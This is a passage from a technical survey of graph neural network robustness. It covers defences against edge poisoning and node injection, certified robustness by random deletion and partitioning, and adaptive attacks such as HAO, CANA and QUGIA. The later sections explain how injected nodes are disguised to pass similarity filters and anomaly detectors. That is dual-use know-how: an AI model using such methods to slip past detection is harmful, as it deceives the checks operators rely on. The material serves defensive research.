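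GAF, introduced in *Graph augmentation against structural poisoning attacks via structure and attribute reconciliation* (2025), is closer to De2GNN. It adds two graphs to the original, one based on similar features and the other on similar neighbourhoods. It removes edges that look irrelevant and weights the rest by both features and structure. A joint GCN then processes all three graphs. GAF's developers report better accuracy than earlier defences, especially when the attacker changes many edges. Because the edge weights depend on both features and structure, an attacker may have to make a false edge look plausible in both, which would be harder than passing a filter based on one.

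### Co-training separate models

Averaging combines models only after training. In co-training, two models with different information also learn from each other during training. *CoG* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to poisoned graphs.

One model relies mainly on features and the other mainly on edges. The feature model can be a plain neural network or a GCN on a graph that joins nodes with similar features. The structure model can be an ordinary GCN or S-MLP, a neural network that receives only coordinates computed from the edges. CoG repeats these steps:

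1. Train each model on the labelled nodes.
2. Let each model predict the classes of the unlabelled nodes, and select its most confident predictions.
3. Add these nodes to the training set with their predicted labels. If the models disagree about a node, use the more confident prediction.

Finally, CoG averages the two models' predicted probabilities. For both this averaging and the selection in step 3, the two models' confidence scores must be on the same scale. Wu and colleagues found that their GCN was underconfident, so the other model's prediction would have been chosen too often when the two disagreed. They therefore divide each model's raw outputs by a number called the temperature, which they choose using separate labelled nodes. This raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points. They also add new labels in the same class proportions as the original ones. If 30% of the original labels are in class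 A and a model adds 250 nodes, 75 of them must be in class A. Without this rule, one large class gradually came to dominate the training set.

When Metattack changed 20% of Cora's edges, a GCN alone reached 59.6% accuracy and Pro-GNN reached 73.3%. Co-training an ordinary GCN with the feature-based GCN gave 76.9%. Replacing the ordinary GCN with S-MLP raised this to about 81%, even though S-MLP alone reached only 54.6%. S-MLP probably helped more because it used no features and so had less in common with the feature-based GCN.

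In co-training, unlike averaging, a wrong label from one model can mislead the other. Wu and colleagues consider this a problem for UM-GNN, an earlier defence in which the feature model learns from the GNN but not the reverse. CoG gained much more accuracy than UM-GNN at higher attack budgets. Co-training also clearly improved on averaging the same models without it, especially on poisoned graphs. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) also conclude in *Towards Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Calibrated Co-Training* that co-training works better than a plain average.

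### When the reconstructions make the same mistakes

The case for fusion depends on the reconstructions making different mistakes. Suppose each of three models assigns the wrong class to 20% of the nodes and all outputs are +1 or −1. If the errors are independent, a plain average is wrong when at least two models are wrong:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

Fusion would almost halve the error rate, from 20% to 10.4%, if the three models made independent errors. If they always made the same mistakes, it would stay at 20%. If they gave identical answers for half of the nodes and made independent errors on the other half, it would be 15.2%.

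More reconstructions help only up to a point. If each output has a random error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the average is:

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, combining three reconstructions reduces the variance by a third, and combining 100 reduces it by just under half. The reduction can't exceed half, however many are combined.

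The reconstructions are unlikely to make independent errors because they all start from the same poisoned graph. A false edge that joins similar nodes and closes a triangle can pass both GCN-Jaccard and a test based on short walks. Two reconstructions can also share a mistake that the attacker didn't cause, such as cutting the edges of a genuine newcomer with unusual interests.

The most direct evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who averaged the predictions of a GCN and a GAT on Cora after Metattack. The average was hardly more robust than either model. Despite their different designs, both models learn from the same false edges, and the attack transfers well between them. Co-training a GCN with S-MLP also helped little, because both depend on the poisoned structure. Combining a GCN with a model that uses only features helped much more.

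This suggests that using different sources of information matters more than using different algorithms. If so, GCN-Jaccard and a graph that connects nodes with similar features are less independent than they look, since both use the features. The same is true of GCN-SVD and a random-walk reconstruction, which both depend on the edges. The errors within each pair may still differ, but the experiments with the GCN, GAT and S-MLP give no reason to assume so.

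A rebuilt graph may also add no new information. Zheng and colleagues measured how much information the node representations in rebuilt graphs contain about the labels. They argue that when a method builds a graph from a set of representations and then passes the same representations through it, the result can't contain more information about the labels than the original representations. In tests on artificial graphs with 1,000 nodes, a plain neural network and a GCN on the rebuilt graph performed about equally well. Removing the learned graph from existing methods also made no significant difference to accuracy.

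Their work concerns graph learning in general rather than poisoning, and a rebuilt graph can still make the information easier to learn from a few labels. On clean Cora, CoG's feature-similarity GCN reached 71.1%, while Jin and colleagues' GCN without edges reached 62.1%, although the experimental settings may not match exactly. In the co-trained pairs, however, the rebuilt graph made little difference on Cora and lowered the score on PubMed. Under Metattack with a 20% budget, a GCN paired with a plain feature network scored 76.7% on Cora and 86.0% on PubMed, compared with 76.9% and 81.8% for one paired with the feature graph.

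### Features can be false too

Features provide the most independent evidence about false edges, but only if the attacker hasn't changed them. Wu and colleagues argue that features are harder to attack, since a person who changes the birthday on a profile must also change the age. Li and colleagues also treat features as relatively trustworthy, because attackers in earlier experiments preferred to change edges.

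This preference depends partly on how the experiments count changes against the attack budget. Changing one edge usually counts the same as changing one entry in the feature matrix, although the edge affects far more of the information passing through the GNN. When Li and colleagues gave feature changes less weight in the budget, their attack made more of them. At an intermediate weight, it damaged an undefended GCN more than when both kinds of change counted equally. GNAT remained more robust than the GCN.

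Large random changes to the features can do serious damage. When Yang and colleagues changed 5% of the feature entries in PubMed at random, the accuracy of AARS fell from 86.2% to 61.7%. They acknowledge that false features can bias the attention weights and strengthen false edges. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2025), a benchmark of models for graphs whose nodes contain text, found a trade-off between robustness to changes in text and robustness to changes in edges. Giving more weight to the features may therefore protect against attacks on the edges but increase the damage from attacks on the features.

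Wu and colleagues tested CoG with a total budget of 20%, divided in different proportions between edges and features, and report that it remained robust. The feature attack targeted the plain neural network inside CoG rather than the full co-training process, so an attack designed for that process might do more damage.

The published tests of De2GNN, GNAT, AARS and CoG described here did not use injected nodes, which can add both false features and false edges. None of the four systems combines a reconstruction based on random-walk scores with a detector that removes injected nodes, so their results don't show how well that combination would work.

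### Learning the weights from poisoned data

Attention weights can only help if the model learns which reconstructions are reliable. With the outputs and scores from the earlier example, a small increase in the score of reconstruction m changes the final result at this rate:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s^{(m)}} = \alpha^{(m)}\big(h^{(m)} - z\big)$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, this is 0.090 × (−1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.16 for the bad reconstruction. If node 1 has the correct label A, raising the bad reconstruction's score would make the result worse, so training lowers it. If the attacker has given node 1 the false label B, training raises the score instead.

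Correct labels don't fully solve the problem. The GNN on the bad reconstruction also learns from node 1's label and may adjust its weights until its output for node 1 is positive. Nothing then pushes its attention score down, even though the GNN may still misclassify unlabelled nodes. In a poisoning attack, the GNNs can fit the few known labels well but perform badly on other nodes, and the attention is trained on the same labels, which provide little evidence of those errors.

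SimP-GCN provides some indirect evidence that learned weights can be unstable. It uses learned scores to combine the given graph with one that joins nodes with similar features. In the CoG experiments on Cora, the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs was 0.6 points on the clean graph. When Metattack changed 20% of the edges, this rose to 6.9 points, compared with 1.6 for Pro-GNN. Wu and colleagues suggest that the scores are unstable because they depend only on the model's internal representations. On Citeseer and PubMed, SimP-GCN's accuracy varied much less.

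De2GNN depends especially on its attention weights because it has only two graphs. If the two graphs give node 1 equally strong outputs of opposite sign, the graph with the higher weight decides the class. With three or more graphs, a majority of sound graphs can outweigh one bad reconstruction, as long as the weights stay close enough to equal.

A defender can reduce these problems by setting aside some labelled nodes. The defender trains the GNNs on the rest and the attention scores on the nodes set aside, where a GNN can't do well just by having fitted the label. The defender can also use these nodes to check whether models trained on different reconstructions make errors on the same nodes. If two models are each wrong on 20% of the nodes and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on about 4%. An overlap of 15% would mean the second reconstruction adds little protection. This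 check requires correct labels, and with only 20 labelled nodes per class, the defender would have few to spare.

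## Voting over random subgraphs and what it can guarantee

Attention weights depend on data that the attacker can change. In a plain vote every model counts equally, so if an attack can reach only a few models, the defender can calculate from the vote counts whether the majority can change. Randomised smoothing builds such a vote from a single graph. The defender repeatedly deletes nodes and edges at random and classifies what remains, then gives each node the class it received most often. The test for backdoors looked for predictions that vary under random deletion, whereas smoothing uses only the majority. *EvA* (2025) explains that smoothing works with any classifier because the vote changes slowly as the input changes.

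A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular prediction. It covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, unlike a test against specific attacks such as Metattack or TDGIA. A certified prediction can still be wrong, so papers report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified.

### How random deletion limits an injected node

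Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, designed a certificate for node injection. The argument has four steps:

1. In each run, delete every node with probability $p_n$, together with its edges, and every edge with probability $p_e$. A deleted node loses its edges but still gets a prediction.
2. An injected node without edges can't pass information to any genuine node.
3. The attack can therefore change a prediction only in runs where some of the injected edges survive.
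4. If these runs are rare compared with the winning class's lead, the majority stays the same.

Suppose the attacker injects ρ nodes with up to τ edges each. The probability that all the injected edges disappear is:

$$\tilde{p} = \big(p_n + (1-p_n)(p_e + p_n - p_e p_n)^{\tau}\big)^{\rho}$$

Deleting an injected node removes all its edges at once. If the node remains, each edge has to be removed separately, either directly or by deleting the node at its other end. With ten injected nodes, five edges each and $p_e$ = 0.9, edge deletion alone removes all 50 false edges in 0.5% of runs. Adding node deletion with $p_n$ = 0.9 raises this to 95%.

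If the GNN's weights are fixed, step 3 is stricter than it needs to be. In a two-layer GNN, for example, a false edge more than two hops from the target cannot affect the target's prediction. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore count only the paths from injected nodes that reach the target. A path of length ℓ survives with probability at most $((1-p_e)(1-p_n))^{\ell}$.

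Suppose the defender keeps edges with probability 0.2 and nodes with probability 0.5. A direct link from an injected node then survives with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and a two-step path with probability 0.1² = 0.01. If three injected nodes each have a direct link to the target, at least one link survives with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. These figures ignore the chance that the target itself is deleted. Counting it would halve the figure for a direct link to 0.05, so the bound is conservative.

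### The vote margin

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the vote shares of the winning class and the runner-up on the clean graph. The margin is the difference between them. The 2024 paper certifies a prediction if the probability that a path survives is less than half the margin, since each affected run can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. The 2023 paper uses this condition:

$$\tilde{p}\,(p_A - p_B + 1) - 1 > 0$$

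The margin must therefore exceed $1/\tilde{p} - 1$. The table applies both conditions to the example.

| Attack | A path survives (at most) | Margin needed, 2024 | All false edges disappear | Margin needed, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One injected node linked to the target | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.053 |
| One injected node linked to the target's neighbour | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.053 |
| Three injected nodes linked to the target | 0.271 | 0.542 | 0.857 | 0.166 |

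The 2023 condition gives the same threshold wherever the false edges are. Since no margin can exceed 1, the condition certifies nothing unless $\tilde{p}$ is above one half. At these deletion rates, three injected nodes with five edges each require a margin of 0.99, and no margin is enough for four such nodes.

The 2023 threshold is slightly too low in some cases because the proof assumes that the loss of the false edges is independent of what happens to the genuine graph. Deleting the target removes both kinds of edge. Suppose the target has so many neighbours that it nearly always keeps some genuine edges unless the defender deletes it, and the classifier votes for A whenever genuine edges remain and in 6% of the other runs. A then leads by 0.53 to 0.47, and the margin of 0.06 passes the threshold of 0.053. But a single false edge survives in 5% of runs, and without it the classifier would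 vote for A in all of them. If the false edge changes these votes, A loses by 0.48 to 0.52. Requiring a margin above $2(1-\tilde{p})$, which is 0.1 here, corrects the error. The 2023 paper's certified figures use the original threshold, so they may be slightly too high for nodes with narrow margins.

### Certified accuracy under evasion and poisoning

In the evasion tests on Cora-ML, Lai, Zhu and colleagues certified 72.9% of test nodes as correct against ten injected nodes with five edges each, compared with a clean accuracy of 73.5%. On Citeseer the figures were 66.6% and 67.4%. Each figure is the best over several deletion rates, so the certified and clean figures for a graph may come from different rates. Smoothing by edge deletion alone certified no nodes on either graph, even against three injected nodes.

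The defense against poisoning treats training and prediction as one procedure. It trains a new GNN on each reduced graph, leaving out nodes without edges, and the resulting 1,000 models vote. In this setting, all the injected edges have to be removed, because a false edge left anywhere in the graph can alter the weights, which affect every prediction. Counting paths to the target is therefore no longer enough.

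In one version, every model votes on every node. In the other, a model abstains on nodes that have no edges left. Abstaining gives stronger certificates, but its proof also assumes that the attacker at most doubles the number of edges on any node. The table shows percentages for Cora-ML, with up to five edges per injected node. The last column gives the measured accuracy under the HAO injection attack.

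| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified, 10 injected nodes | Certified, 30 | Certified, 50 | Under HAO, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 81.6 | – | – | – | 76.4 |
| All models vote, $p_e$ = 0.1, $p_n$ = 0.7 | 81.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80.8 |
| All models vote, $p_e$ = 0.8, $p_n$ = 0.9 | 57.1 | 31.1 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 54.3 |
| Models may abstain, $p_e$ = 0.1, $p_n$ = 0.9 | 78.4 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 2.1 | 76.2 |

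The most accurate defence under HAO has no certificate against ten injected nodes. A certificate gives a lower limit on robustness, so lacking one doesn't mean that an attack will succeed. But a defender who wants a certificate has to delete more nodes and accept lower accuracy under HAO.

Hardly any prediction remains certified against 50 injected nodes, even though they make up less than 2% of the graph. When models abstain on nodes that have no edges in their subgraphs, a node with six neighbours gets votes from only about 43 of the 1,000 models.

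### Sharing one budget across many targets

A certificate for one node at a time assumes that the attacker can use the whole budget on that node, but a real attacker produces a single poisoned or altered graph and has to divide the budget among all the targets.

Suppose there are 100 targets with a vote margin of 0.5 each, and the defender uses the deletion rates from the example. Two direct links reach a target with probability 0.19, which is below half the margin, but three reach it with probability 0.271. An attacker with ten injected nodes and six edges per node can give any one target three links, so every individual certificate fails. But the attacker has only 60 edges, so if we ignore longer paths, at most 20 targets can get three links and at least 80 keep their predictions. A collective certificate proves this kind of bound on how many predictions will survive, without identifying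 which ones.

Lai, Pan and colleagues find the worst case by choosing false edges that maximise the number of targets whose path probability reaches half their margin. This problem is NP-hard, so they allow fractional edges, which turns it into a linear programme that takes about a minute to solve. Fractional edges give the imaginary attacker more options than a real one has, so the certificate stays valid but may be too pessimistic.

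The table shows the percentage of 100 targets certified on Cora-ML under evasion, with $p_e$ = 0.9, $p_n$ = 0.8 and six edges per injected node.

| Certificate | 20 injected nodes | 50 | 100 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node at a time | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collective | 95.0 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 72.6 |

The individual certificates all fail together because $\tilde{p}$ drops from 0.63 with 20 injected nodes to 0.32 with 50. At 20 nodes, the fractional edges make the collective certificate weaker than the individual ones. The defender can compute both from the same votes and use the better result. On Citeseer, with four edges per injected node, the collective certificate still covered 81.2% of targets against 140 injected nodes.

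These percentages are higher than certified accuracies would be, because all the targets were nodes the model had classified correctly. If clean accuracy were 75%, for example, certifying 72.6% of the correct predictions would give a certified accuracy of about 54%.

The method also deletes so much of the graph that a node with six neighbours keeps at least one edge in only about 2% of runs. In the rest, the model classifies the node by its own features, so much of the guarantee comes from hardly using the graph. A plain neural network that never uses edges is immune to injected nodes under evasion, and a certificate is therefore useful only if the smoothed model is more accurate than that network. Lai, Pan and colleagues discarded deletion rates that failed this test on the clean graph.

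### Fixed partitions against poisoning

Newer certificates against poisoning replace random deletion with a fixed division of the graph. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents PGNNCert, which covers changes to edges, features and nodes. The version best suited to injection treats each edge as two one-way edges and uses a hash function to put all of a node's outgoing edges into one of S subgraphs. It trains a separate GNN on each subgraph.

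An injected node can send information in only one subgraph, however many edges it has, so it changes at most one vote. If 40 of 50 GNNs vote for A and 10 for B, 14 injected nodes can at most narrow the vote to 26 to 24, so A still wins. This guarantee is certain because it involves no sampling, whereas the bi-smoothing experiments estimated vote shares with 99% confidence. The proof assumes that the attacker can't add labelled training nodes.

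With 50 subgraphs, PGNNCert lowered a GCN's clean accuracy from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 85% on PubMed. With 60 subgraphs, it certified 58.8% of the test nodes in Cora-ML against 25 injected nodes, with no limit on those nodes' edges. Bi-smoothing could handle far fewer injected nodes at similar certified accuracy.

But each GNN receives only about a fiftieth of the edges, which leaves most nodes with no neighbours. *AuditVotes* (2025) also attributes the low accuracy of such methods to how little information each subgraph contains. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls PGNNCert's certificates for edge changes vacuous because the accuracy they guarantee is lower than that of a network that uses no edges.

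Their own method, ST-GPA, combines voting with reconstruction:

1. Assign each edge to one of k parts by hashing the features of its two endpoints. Every part contains all the nodes.
2. Train a GNN on each part, and add edges between the nodes it most confidently places in the same class.
3. Train a second GNN on each enlarged part.
4. Take a majority vote over the second GNNs.

The added edges make each part useful again. ST-GPA builds them separately in each part, so one poisoned edge still changes only one vote. With hundreds of parts, clean accuracy on Cora-ML was about 76%, close to the 79% of a GCN trained on the whole graph. When the edges were not added, the vote on Cora-ML was less accurate than the network without edges.

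A defender can use this guarantee without a clean copy of the graph. The guarantee covers both added and deleted edges, so it also applies from the poisoned graph back to the clean one. If the vote on the poisoned graph has a large enough margin to withstand 30 edge changes, and the attacker made no more than 30, the clean graph would have produced the same prediction.

ST-GPA's guarantee covers changes to edges and labels, but not injected nodes. Since every part contains all the nodes, an injected node would appear in every part, and step 2 could link it to genuine nodes in each one. A single injected node might then change every vote. The method also relies on homophily, and step 2 is too computationally demanding for ogbn-arxiv.

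### Why the proof fails for learned attention

These proofs rely on two properties that attention over reconstructions usually lacks. First, each vote has a fixed weight, so changing one vote out of 50 moves the result by a known amount. With attention, however, raising one score can reverse the whole result, as in the earlier example. Second, each subgraph contributes only a single vote. Attention combines representations of any magnitude, so an extreme output can outweigh the others even with a modest weight.

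Second, the attack must be able to affect only a minority of the models. In De2GNN and GNAT, a single injected node can affect every reconstruction, so replacing De2GNN's attention with a majority vote would not produce a certificate. Learned weights also connect the models, because training adjusts the weights using all the models' outputs together.

Attention with limited weights could keep part of the guarantee if the models came from separate parts of the graph. Suppose 40 of 50 models vote for A and ten for B, and no model can have more than twice the weight of another. If an attack changes six votes and sets all the weights within that limit, A still wins by at least 34 to 32. If it changes seven, A can lose 34 to 33. The certified budget is therefore six changed votes, down from 14 with equal weights, but attention can still favour the better models to a limited extent.

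If only one of three reconstructions is right about a node, attention can in principle favor it, but a plain majority vote will follow the other two if they agree.

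## Attackers who adapt to the defence

When only one of the three reconstructions is sound, attention that favours it protects a node only until the attacker spoils that reconstruction too. Most of the experiments described so far don't test this, because the researchers optimised the attack against an ordinary GCN and then gave the attacked graph to the defended model. The attacker therefore wasted part of the budget on changes that the defence removed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the changes. The attacker may know only which regularity the defence relies on, or may have the complete model with its weights.

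Each regularity leaves the attacker some room to respect it, usually at a cost.

| What the defender assumes | A change that respects the assumption | What it costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Linked nodes have similar features | Injected nodes resemble their neighbours | Each injected node does less damage |
| Genuine edges belong to triangles | False edges go to nodes that already share an edge | Fewer combinations of targets |
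| A few strong patterns describe the graph | False edges go to nodes with many neighbours | Fewer useful edges to choose from |
| Injected nodes have several suspicious edges | Each injected node has one edge | More injected nodes |
| Attackers mainly add edges | The attacker deletes genuine edges | Control over existing edges |

### The cost of looking ordinary

In the six-node graph, an injected node x with value −5 differs from node 1 by 6 and lowers node 1's average to −0.5, which changes node 1's class. The attacker can make x less conspicuous by setting its value to −1, so that it differs from node 1 by only 2, the same as the difference across the genuine edge between nodes 3 and 4. But node 1's average is then 0.5, so node 1 stays in class A and the attack fails.

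Suppose the defender deletes every edge whose endpoints differ by more than 4. This stops any single injected node from changing node 1's class, because the injected node would need a feature below −3, which differs from node 1's by more than 4. Node 3 is less safe because one of its genuine neighbours belongs to class B. If x has the feature −2.5 and an edge to node 3, the two differ by only 3.5, so the filter keeps the edge. Node 3's average is then (1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 2.5) / 5 = −0.1, which changes its class.

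The attacker can also replace one extreme node with several moderate ones. Two injected nodes at −2 pass the filter and lower node 1's average to (3 − 4) / 5 = −0.2. If the filter allows a difference of at most 2, the attacker needs four nodes at −1. Any stricter filter would also cut the genuine edge between nodes 3 and 4.

### Injected nodes that resemble their neighbours

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied the same trade-off on real graphs in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*. They proved that, against a simplified GNN with no defence, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best edge modification, with an equal or smaller budget. An attacker can replace a false edge between two genuine nodes with an injected node that links them, then adjust the injected node's features to do more damage.

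Those adjustments make the injected node less and less like its target. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for idealised graphs in which all nodes in a class have the same features, a simple similarity filter can make this kind of injection no more harmful than the edge modification it replaced. This helps explain why GNNGuard does so well against ordinary injection attacks.

With Chen and colleagues' harmonious adversarial objective (HAO), the attacker tries both to cause mistakes and to keep each injected node similar to its neighbours. The attack therefore breaks the assumption that a false edge joins dissimilar nodes. HAO can be added to existing injection attacks. Chen and colleagues tested it in evasion attacks on 38 models and six graphs. The attacker optimised the injected nodes against a GCN and had no access to the defended models.

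The untargeted test on Computers, a network of products bought together, let the attacker inject 300 nodes with up to 150 edges each. A GNNGuard variant with adversarial training was 91.68% accurate on the clean graph and 85.82% accurate under PGD, a standard attack. When the attacker added HAO, accuracy fell to 55.62%. A network that ignored the graph and used only the node features did much better, at 84.1%.

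The table shows the results for other models under the same attack, in per cent. Layer normalisation rescales each node's representation, which limits the effect of extreme values.

| Graph | Model | Clean | PGD | PGD with HAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | GNNGuard | 91.6 | 84.9 | 54.3 |
| Computers | GNNGuard variant with adversarial training and layer normalisation | 91.0 | 90.9 | 87.8 |
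| Computers | RGCN | 92.2 | 67.1 | 68.8 |
| Cora | GNNGuard | 83.6 | 83.1 | 44.0 |
| Cora | GNNGuard variant with adversarial training and layer normalisation | 83.5 | 82.5 | 78.0 |
| Cora | RGCN | 84.6 | 63.2 | 62.6 |

HAO barely affects RGCN, which doesn't compare features. It does the most harm to GNNGuard, which had almost completely stopped the standard attack on Cora. GNNGuard with layer normalisation held up much better, although another attack with HAO lowered its accuracy on Cora to 69.5%. A similarity filter can therefore still help against HAO, but only as one of several protections.

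Targeted attacks needed far fewer injected nodes. On ogbn-arxiv, the attacker injected 120 nodes to make the model misclassify 800 targets. GNNGuard classified 69.2% of the targets correctly under PGD and 13.9% when the attacker added HAO.

### Injected nodes that pass anomaly detectors

An injected node can resemble its neighbours and still look abnormal in other respects. In *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022) ran five general anomaly detectors on a graph of Amazon products from the ogbn-products dataset. The detectors found 98% of the nodes injected by an attack called G-NIA. Adding HAO to the attack reduced the share only to 91%.

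The CANA attack breaks the assumption that injected nodes and their surroundings look unusual. While the attacker optimises the injected nodes, a second model learns to tell their neighbourhoods from genuine ones, and the attacker tries to fool it. Each neighbourhood includes features and edges up to two steps from the node.

Tao and colleagues tested the attacks against the five detectors, GNNGuard and the adversarial training method FLAG. In these evasion attacks, the attacker had no access to the model and injected one node per target, for a total equal to a fifth of the graph's nodes. The table shows the percentage of targets that the model misclassified. Isolation forest is one of the five detectors. The model classifies the targets after the detector has removed suspicious nodes.

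| Graph and attack | Defence | Clean | Basic attack | With HAO | With CANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, G-NIA | Isolation forest | 25.3 | 21.7 | 25.8 | 56.1 |
| Products, TDGIA | Isolation forest | 25.3 | 44.1 | 26.0 | 48.8 |
| Products, TDGIA | GNNGuard | 19.3 | 39.2 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| Reddit, PGD | Isolation forest | 9.2 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 43.3 |
| Reddit, PGD | GNNGuard | 17.6 | 24.8 | 52.2 | 34.8 |

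On Reddit, HAO works best against GNNGuard, which compares neighbours, and CANA works best against the anomaly detector. On the product graph, both kinds of concealment weaken TDGIA against GNNGuard. An attack that passes one test may fail another, which supports combining defences that examine different things. Because the budget is large, these results are less relevant to an attacker who can create only a few accounts.

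### Near copies of the victim

*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called QUGIA. The attacker first links each injected node to a victim and some of the victim's neighbours. The node starts with a copy of the victim's features, and the attacker may change only a limited number of them, so the two nodes' features stay similar. Because the false edges close triangles, they can also pass the two-step walk test.

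The attacker optimises the features by repeatedly querying the target model, without knowing its weights or using a stand-in model. An operator could make this harder by limiting queries. Liu and colleagues tested QUGIA in evasion attacks on three undefended GNNs and on three defences that use feature similarity: GNNGuard, a faster variant of it, and RGAT, a robust version of GAT.

The table shows average scores when injected nodes equal 5% of the graph. Lower scores mean a stronger attack. The paper calls the scores test accuracy, but some reach 1.000, so they are probably fractions of the accuracy on the clean graph.

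| Graph | Models | TDGIA | TDGIA with HAO | QUGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Undefended | 0.899 | 0.929 | 0.815 |
| Cora | Defended | 0.984 | 0.909 | 0.818 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Undefended | 0.900 | 0.934 | 0.778 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Defended | 0.989 | 0.909 | 0.765 |

HAO makes TDGIA stronger against defended models and weaker against undefended ones, as one would expect if concealing an attack weakens it. QUGIA is stronger than TDGIA, with or without HAO, against both groups, and it harms both about equally. An attacker can therefore sometimes gain both power and concealment by using a better attack.

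### Text and single edges

HAO, CANA and QUGIA choose feature vectors directly. In a network of papers or posts, an attacker has to write text, which the operator's software converts into features. A vector that fools both the GNN and the filter may not correspond to any readable text. The operator could also change the software, and the same words would then produce different features. Results for freely chosen vectors may therefore overstate the danger to text graphs. However, an attacker who can produce fluent text with the right features would also avoid suspicion from human readers.

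An attacker can also avoid detection by giving each injected node a single edge, which defeats a defender who waits for several suspicious edges before deleting a node. Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, tested such an attack, TIRBA, with one injected node and one edge per target. TIRBA uses reinforcement learning to propose the injected node, with the increase in the victim model's error as the reward. They ran it as an evasion attack on Cora, Citeseer, Cora-ML and PubMed, and the misclassification rate approached 94% on PubMed.

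TIRBA is meant to choose features and edges together, but the main results mostly test the choice of features, because the budget is one edge and it must go to the target. Lan and Yuan tested the attack on four ordinary GNNs (GCN, SGC, APPNP and GAT) without any defence. Their method judges the attack's progress by measuring how far the target's representation differs from those of its genuine neighbours, so a successful attack may leave a difference that a similarity filter could detect.

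### Seven defences under adaptive attack

The attackers in these injection studies had no access to the weights of the model they attacked. The most thorough study of attackers with complete knowledge is *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, by Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven before running any experiments, usually the most cited in a category. The seven were GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, RGCN, GDC with Soft Median, and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the features.

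Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks against each defence using full knowledge of the model, its weights, the data and the defence itself. The attacker could add and delete edges between existing nodes but could not inject new ones. They tested both evasion and poisoning on Cora-ML and Citeseer. To be fair to the defences, they first tuned each one to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on clean graphs.

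They summarise the results of untargeted attacks over many budgets in one score:

$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

Here c(b) is the accuracy under the strongest attack with budget b, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a network that uses only features. The integral stops at $b_0$, where the defended model is no better than that network. A score of 100 means perfect accuracy at every budget, and 0 means no advantage over ignoring the graph.

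The adaptive attacks lowered this score, or a similar one for targeted attacks, by 40% on average compared with attacks designed for a plain GCN. Under untargeted attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well as it. GCN-SVD did worst, and its accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attacker changed only 2% of the edges. GRAND and the Soft Median stayed more robust than the GCN in some settings, though by less than their developers had reported.

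Adding edges to nodes with many neighbours was an especially effective attack against GCN-SVD, while deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median. Many reconstruction methods can't restore deleted edges. However, an attacker who can only inject nodes can't delete genuine edges, so these results may overstate what that attacker could do.

Knowing the defence also made some attacks quick to develop. A first working attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour, and one on GCN-SVD took about three days. Pro-GNN was harder to attack because it combines several terms, and changes that worked on one trained copy often failed on another trained from a different random start. The researchers had to combine several techniques to overcome this.

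*Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later used the attacked graphs from this study to test defences on Cora. The table shows each model's RAUC score under the attack designed for the GCN and under the attack designed for that model.

| Model | Poisoning, GCN attack | Poisoning, own attack | Evasion, GCN attack | Evasion, own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
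| GCN | 15 | 15 | 34 | 34 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 36 | 23 | 42 | 36 |
| GCN-SVD | 23 | 3 | 35 | 2 |
| Pro-GNN | 17 | 12 | – | – |
| GNNGuard | 30 | 19 | 46 | 37 |
| RGCN | 20 | 14 | 34 | 31 |
| GRAND | 26 | 21 | 43 | 41 |
| GDC with Soft Median | 34 | 26 | 44 | 42 |

Every defence scores lower under an attack designed for it. Nearly all scores are also lower for poisoning than for evasion, although both had the same maximum budget. Under poisoning, GCN-Jaccard appears to more than double the GCN's score, but only when the attacker doesn't take the defence into account. For poisoning attacks on single nodes, Mujkanovic and colleagues only reused changes found in evasion attacks, so stronger poisoning attacks may exist.

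Adaptive poisoning with injected nodes remains much less studied. GANI weakened GCN-Jaccard, but its developers did not design it specifically for that defence.

### GOOD-AT and the trade-off between power and detectability

Li and colleagues accept that attackers can get around any single regularity chosen in advance. Their defence against evasion, GOOD-AT, instead learns from examples how false edges differ from genuine ones:

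1. Train a GCN on the clean graph.
2. Attack it with PGD to produce false edges.
3. Train a small neural network to distinguish the original edges from the false ones, using the features and GCN representations of both endpoints.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get several detectors. PGD selects its changes partly at random, so each detector learns from different false edges.
5. In the graph under attack, delete every edge that at least one detector flags, then classify the nodes with the GCN.

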